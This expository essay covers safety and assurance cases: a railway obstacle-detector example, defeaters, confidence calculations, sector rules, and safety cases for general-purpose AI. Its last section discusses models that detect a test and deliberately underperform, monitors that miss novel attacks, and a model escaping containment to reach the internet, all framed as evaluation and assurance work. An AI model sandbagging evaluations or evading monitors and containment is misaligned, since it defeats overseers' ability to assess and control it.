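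The specification gives the detector 2 seconds to report an obstacle and allows it to miss 1 in 1,000. The environment model allows another 3 seconds for the radio and brakes, and assumes that the train then slows by 0.7 metres per second every second. At 100 kilometres an hour, or 27.8 metres per second, it needs

27.8 × 5 + 27.8² / (2 × 0.7) ≈ 139 + 552 = 691 metres.

This is less than 800, so the requirement follows from the specification and the environment model. The railway still needs evidence for each part of its theory, and a reviewer can raise a defeater against each:

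| Part of the theory | Evidence it needs | Defeater |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement: people and vehicles are the obstacles that matter | A hazard analysis and the accident records of similar crossings | Timber that falls off a lorry could derail a train |
| Specification: the detector misses at most 1 obstacle in 1,000 | 3,000 random trials without a miss | Staff recorded the right answers by watching the same camera's pictures |
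| Environment model: trains slow by 0.7 m/s² | Braking tests on this line | All the tests took place in summer, and wet leaves make rails slippery |
| Mechanism: the network responds to an obstacle's outline | Trials in which staff cover a car's headlights and change nothing else | The trials took place by day, when headlights hardly show |
| Scope: day and night, in rain but not in snow | Results for each condition, and a way to detect snow | A camera with snow on its lens may show an empty crossing |

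The timber is a rebutting defeater. The railway can answer it by extending the requirement to any object more than half a metre across, but the detector then needs new trials with such objects. The way staff recorded the right answers undermines the evidence for the specification. If a man in a dark coat can't be seen against the rails in the picture, both the network and the staff will miss him, and no failure will be recorded. Staff should place the obstacles themselves, so that the right answer doesn't depend on the camera.

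If wet leaves reduce the braking to 0.4 metres per second every second, a train at full speed needs about 1,105 metres to stop. Better software would barely shorten that distance. The railway could instead limit trains to 80 kilometres an hour in autumn, which would reduce the distance to about 730 metres.

Engineers have to repeat the headlight trials at night. By day, the network would find a car with covered headlights even if it relied on headlights at night, so a daytime success hardly helps show whether it uses the lights or the car's outline after dark. To detect snow on the lens, engineers could paint a pattern on a board beside the rails and write a short conventional program that looks for it in every picture. If the program can't find the pattern, the system treats the crossing as occupied. Snow could still cover another part of the lens, and the railway might record that as a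 remaining risk, along with the name of the person who accepted it.

Pooling the 3,000 trials can hide a weak spot. If only 8 of them took place in fog, eight successes are compatible with a detector that misses nearly a third of obstacles in fog. *CUBICS* (2026) is a framework for keeping such evidence separate for each situation. It uses *subjective logic*, a form of probability that represents uncertainty from lack of evidence separately from belief. In its usual version, r successes and s failures give

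belief = r / (r + s + 2), uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2).

With 8 successes in fog, belief is 0.80 and uncertainty is 0.20. With 998 successes in dry daylight, belief is 0.998 and uncertainty is 0.002. The engineer can see from this where she needs more trials.

*CUBICS* attaches these figures to an *assume-guarantee contract* for each safety-relevant component. The detector's contract might assume a clean lens and working lamps, and guarantee a report within 2 seconds at the stated miss rate. The team responsible for the brakes needs to know only the guarantee, so the argument about the brakes can stay as it is if the railway buys a new detector that meets the same contract. McGeorge and Glomsrud use such contracts to divide a large safety case into modules.

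Evidence may also concern the wrong system or the wrong environment. In *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP*, Murugesan, Wong and colleagues (2024) have engineers record each claim as an object, a property and an environment, so that a logic program can look for mismatches. In their example, a father must decide whether a student called Tim can safely drive his son to a football game. The case includes Tim's driving licence, but the licence may be from another state, and the case contains nothing about the car's condition. The tool could detect a mismatch between summer braking tests and a claim about the whole year if someone had recorded the season.

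People naturally want one confidence figure for the whole case. If each of the railway's five claims deserves 95 per cent confidence and their doubts are independent, the confidence in all five together is 0.95⁵, or 77 per cent. If the doubts may be connected, the engineer can add the five doubts of 5 per cent each and conclude that the confidence is at least 75 per cent. With twenty independent claims, the figure falls to 36 per cent if each claim deserves 95 per cent confidence, and to 82 per cent if each deserves 99. Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway examined twelve published methods for calculating confidence in safety cases and found that every one could give implausible results. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) assesses confidence from four perspectives, only one of which is probability. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield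 and Rushby, 2025) proposes a method of calculation that handles claims differently according to how independent they are.

### How practitioners come to trust a case

For *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) interviewed 19 people who had worked on real assurance cases, mostly for cars, aircraft and defence. All 19 relied on review, 12 had used defeaters, and 9 had compared cases with checklists. Only two had calculated confidence for a real system, and 13 had a low opinion of such calculations. Some thought a baseless number was worse than none because managers would trust it.

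The workload is another obstacle. One recent method requires an analyst to choose four numbers for each claim at the bottom of the argument and three for each claim above. An industrial case can have about 500 claims and other elements. If 300 of these were claims at the bottom and 200 were claims above, the analyst would have to choose 1,800 numbers, and another analyst might choose quite different ones.

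Defeaters had more support. One interviewee's company had written a safety case for every release of its product. When it first searched the cases systematically for doubts, it found about 25 problems that ordinary review had evidently missed, and about 12 of them were difficult to fix. This is one person's account. Interviewees also found it hard to know when to stop looking for doubts.

Practitioners and researchers disagree about whether resolving a defeater should raise confidence or only restore the confidence lost when the defeater was raised. One scheme scores a case by the number of defeaters resolved, such as 8 out of 10. An author could raise that score to 98 out of 100 by adding ninety trivial defeaters and resolving them all, without making the system any safer.

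Diemert and colleagues recruited through their own professional contacts, so enthusiasts are probably overrepresented in the sample. Even so, only 6 of the 19 said they had used a confidence assessment to support a decision to deploy a system. Twelve said they or their organisations wrote cases to comply with a standard, regulation or contract.

Someone writing a safety case for compliance has a reason to make it persuasive. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The official review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the key dangers, and that the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown successfully for thirty years. In *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) support safety cases but accept that they can become a paper exercise. They also concede that industries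 adopted safety cases because they seemed sensible, not because there was conclusive evidence that they work.

Such evidence would be hard to get, since a regulator is unlikely to license some nuclear power stations without safety cases just to compare them with the rest. But an official can also use the likelihood ratio to judge a single safety case. A supplier who wants approval will deliver a well-written case whether or not the system is safe, so the quality of the writing is weak evidence. The official learns more if an independent team had the time, access and incentive to write a countercase and still found no serious defeater.

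### What the sector rules require

Approval rules differ in how much of a theory they require. Some guidance for learned components calls for a full safety case. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages: scope, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Engineers finish each by writing part of the safety case.

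The guidance derives requirements for the learned part from hazards of the whole system. In one example, a car 50 metres from a crossing must identify the pedestrians there in their correct positions. Engineers turn this into a requirement that any box the detector draws around a pedestrian be at most 10 per cent larger, in any dimension, than the smallest box that would contain the pedestrian. They need another requirement for missed pedestrians, because a detector that misses someone draws no box to measure.

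The argument for the component assumes that its safety requirements are correct, which the case for the whole system must establish. The learned component can have lighter requirements if a conventional component backs it up. Hawkins and colleagues wrote mainly for networks that stop learning before release. None of the six stages is devoted to explaining how a trained network reaches its answers.

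For road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers safety requirements for AI components, the data used to train and test them, and an argument that the evidence is sufficient. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, requires an independently assessed safety case for the complete vehicle. It lists many topics the case should address but doesn't set a number of test miles or a pass mark. Diemert and colleagues found practitioners using the standard as a checklist. This can reveal that a safety case omits a topic such as snow, but including the topic doesn't show that the car can drive in snow.

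UN Regulation 157, which governs cars that keep their lane without a driver's attention, contains a more exact specification. In its original version of 2020, the car must avoid a collision with a vehicle that cuts in from another lane and stays visible for long enough beforehand, if

time to collision > v / (2 × 6) + 0.35,

where v is the difference in speed in metres per second. The formula assumes that the car can brake at 6 metres per second every second, and 0.35 seconds is the allowance for reacting. At a difference of 10 metres per second, the car must avoid any collision that is more than about 1.18 seconds away when the other vehicle moves in. The regulators have thus written part of the environment model into the rule. Authorities also audit the manufacturer's safety concept and test the car on tracks and roads. The tests measure whether it brakes in time, not how its software recognises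 the other vehicle. Drafts of a broader UN regulation for automated driving add a safety case.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published guidance in March 2024 for machine learning that assists people or works alongside them. Under it, applicants define the operational domain, derive requirements for the data, and document how they trained and tested the model. They should also give *generalisation bounds*, which limit how much worse the model may do on new data than on its training data. These bounds normally assume that the new data come from the same source as the training data, so they would not cover the taxiway after the airport repaints its lines.

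EASA also asks for some explanation of the model's behaviour, suited to the needs of engineers, accident investigators and pilots. But it anticipates that a sufficient explanation may not be possible, and allows other measures to reduce the remaining risk. The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE have been jointly drafting a process standard, ARP6983/ED-324, that would fit machine learning into aviation's existing process of requirements, reviews and records.

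The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a different problem, because makers of medical devices want to keep retraining their models. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (Alglave and Cousot, 2026) illustrates the risk with an AI agent that helps a woman renew her passport. After the agent checks her draft and records that it is ready, she edits a required field. The record is still true of the old draft, but the agent can't rely on it for the new one. Similarly, the FDA can't rely on a clinical test of last year's model for a retrained one.

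Under the FDA's guidance of December 2024, a manufacturer can submit a *predetermined change control plan* with the device. The plan describes the intended changes and how the manufacturer will retrain and test each new version, and it assesses the benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission. The FDA has then accepted a claim about the procedure, namely that any version that passes these tests will be safe and effective enough.

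That claim needs its own evidence, because a version no better than the old one can pass by luck. If each such version has a 5 per cent chance of passing, and the manufacturer trains 20 of them and tests them independently, the chance that at least one passes is 64 per cent. The plan should therefore limit how often the manufacturer may try again, and keep the test data away from the people who train the model.

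| Rules | Parts of a theory they require | Evidence they accept | Where tests or records are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMLAS | Requirements that follow from hazards, surroundings, the component's role | Checked data, verification results, tests of the installed component | How the trained model works |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Safety requirements, conditions of use, an argument | Data records, safety analyses, tests | How the trained model works |
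| UL 4600 | Claims, hazards, operational domain, an argument | Whatever the argument can justify, including data from service | Any component for which the argument shows that they suffice |
| UN Regulation 157 | A specification with numerical limits, a safety concept | Audits, track tests, road tests | How the car recognises other traffic |
| EASA guidance | Operational domain, requirements, some explanation | Training records, tests, generalisation bounds | Parts of the model that nobody can explain, if other measures limit the risk |
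| SAE and EUROCAE drafts | Requirements for the system, data and model | Reviews, tests, records of each step | How the trained model works |
| FDA change-control plan | Limits on each change, an assessment of its effects | Tests under a protocol agreed in advance | Why the new version performs better |

None of these rules requires a full causal account of a trained network, a requirement that would currently exclude almost every useful network. They come closest to requiring a theory of the system where they deal with hazards, requirements and the operational domain. The official at the aviation authority could therefore receive a complete file that doesn't answer her question about the new yellow paint, unless she asks for an answer.

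### Safety cases for general-purpose AI

All these rules depend on somebody knowing what the system is for. A general-purpose language model might summarise a patient's notes and also write marketing emails. Its developer can't list the hazards of every use, and a hospital using it can't inspect how it was trained. In their BIG argument ("balanced, integrated and grounded"), Habli and colleagues therefore divide the safety case into four parts. The first covers ethical trade-offs, such as privacy against safety. The second covers the system in which people use the model, including its backups and human oversight. The third uses AMLAS to cover any models trained for one purpose, and the fourth covers the dangerous capabilities and safeguards of any general-purpose model.

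They object that most safety cases for the most capable models have dealt only with the fourth part, which covers whether the model could help someone build a weapon or could itself escape control. A hospital would learn little from such a case about whether a summary might omit an allergy. The division assigns each claim to people who can find evidence for it, but someone still has to check that the parts fit together.

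*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* offers templates for these cases and identifies further difficulties. Developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training, and a supplier may update the model without telling the company that uses it. There may also be no agreed right answer to test against. Engineers then often argue that the model is no worse than the people or software that did the job before. But those people or that software may never have been certified, so the comparison can be sound even if both they and the model are unacceptable.

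Developers may also claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability, such as writing a working cyber attack, and show that it failed every test. A model that lacks the ability will fail, but a model that has it may also fail if the testers gave it poor tools or too few attempts, or if it detected the test and performed below its ability. The likelihood ratio can therefore be close to 1, however many tests the model failed. The developer can improve the evidence by testing whether the same methods bring out the ability in another model known to have it.

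*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies Assurance 2.0 to the misuse of a model for cyber attacks. Its example includes the claim that monitoring detects all novel attacks within a day. The evidence has to show that the monitors recognise such attacks and do so in time. The example also includes a defeater, which is a doubt about the argument, in this case about the timing. If the doubt is serious and nobody can remove or reduce it, the case fails to establish its main claim. A log of detected attacks would not be enough evidence, because it leaves out the attacks that the monitors missed. The developer would have to plant new kinds of attack and measure how long the monitors took to find them.

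Published evidence about such models consists mostly of measurements. Developers usually release a model with a *system card*, a report on the tests they ran. Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, reports how often the model refused harmful requests, resisted manipulation and misbehaved in artificial scenarios. In the experiment described earlier, researchers went further. They suppressed the model's recognition of such scenarios and identified an internal cause of some of its behaviour under test. But their results don't let anyone predict how the model will behave with a new set of tools.

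In September 2026 OpenAI said that safety cases should precede further frontier training. Nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet, so a case at that stage has to rely on predictions from earlier models and on claims about the training environment, such as the claim that the model can't reach the internet. Before training starts, skilled attackers who know how the barrier between the model and the internet works could try to break through it. Their results would be better evidence than the previous model's failure to get out, because a weaker model would probably have failed even if the barrier had a hole in it.
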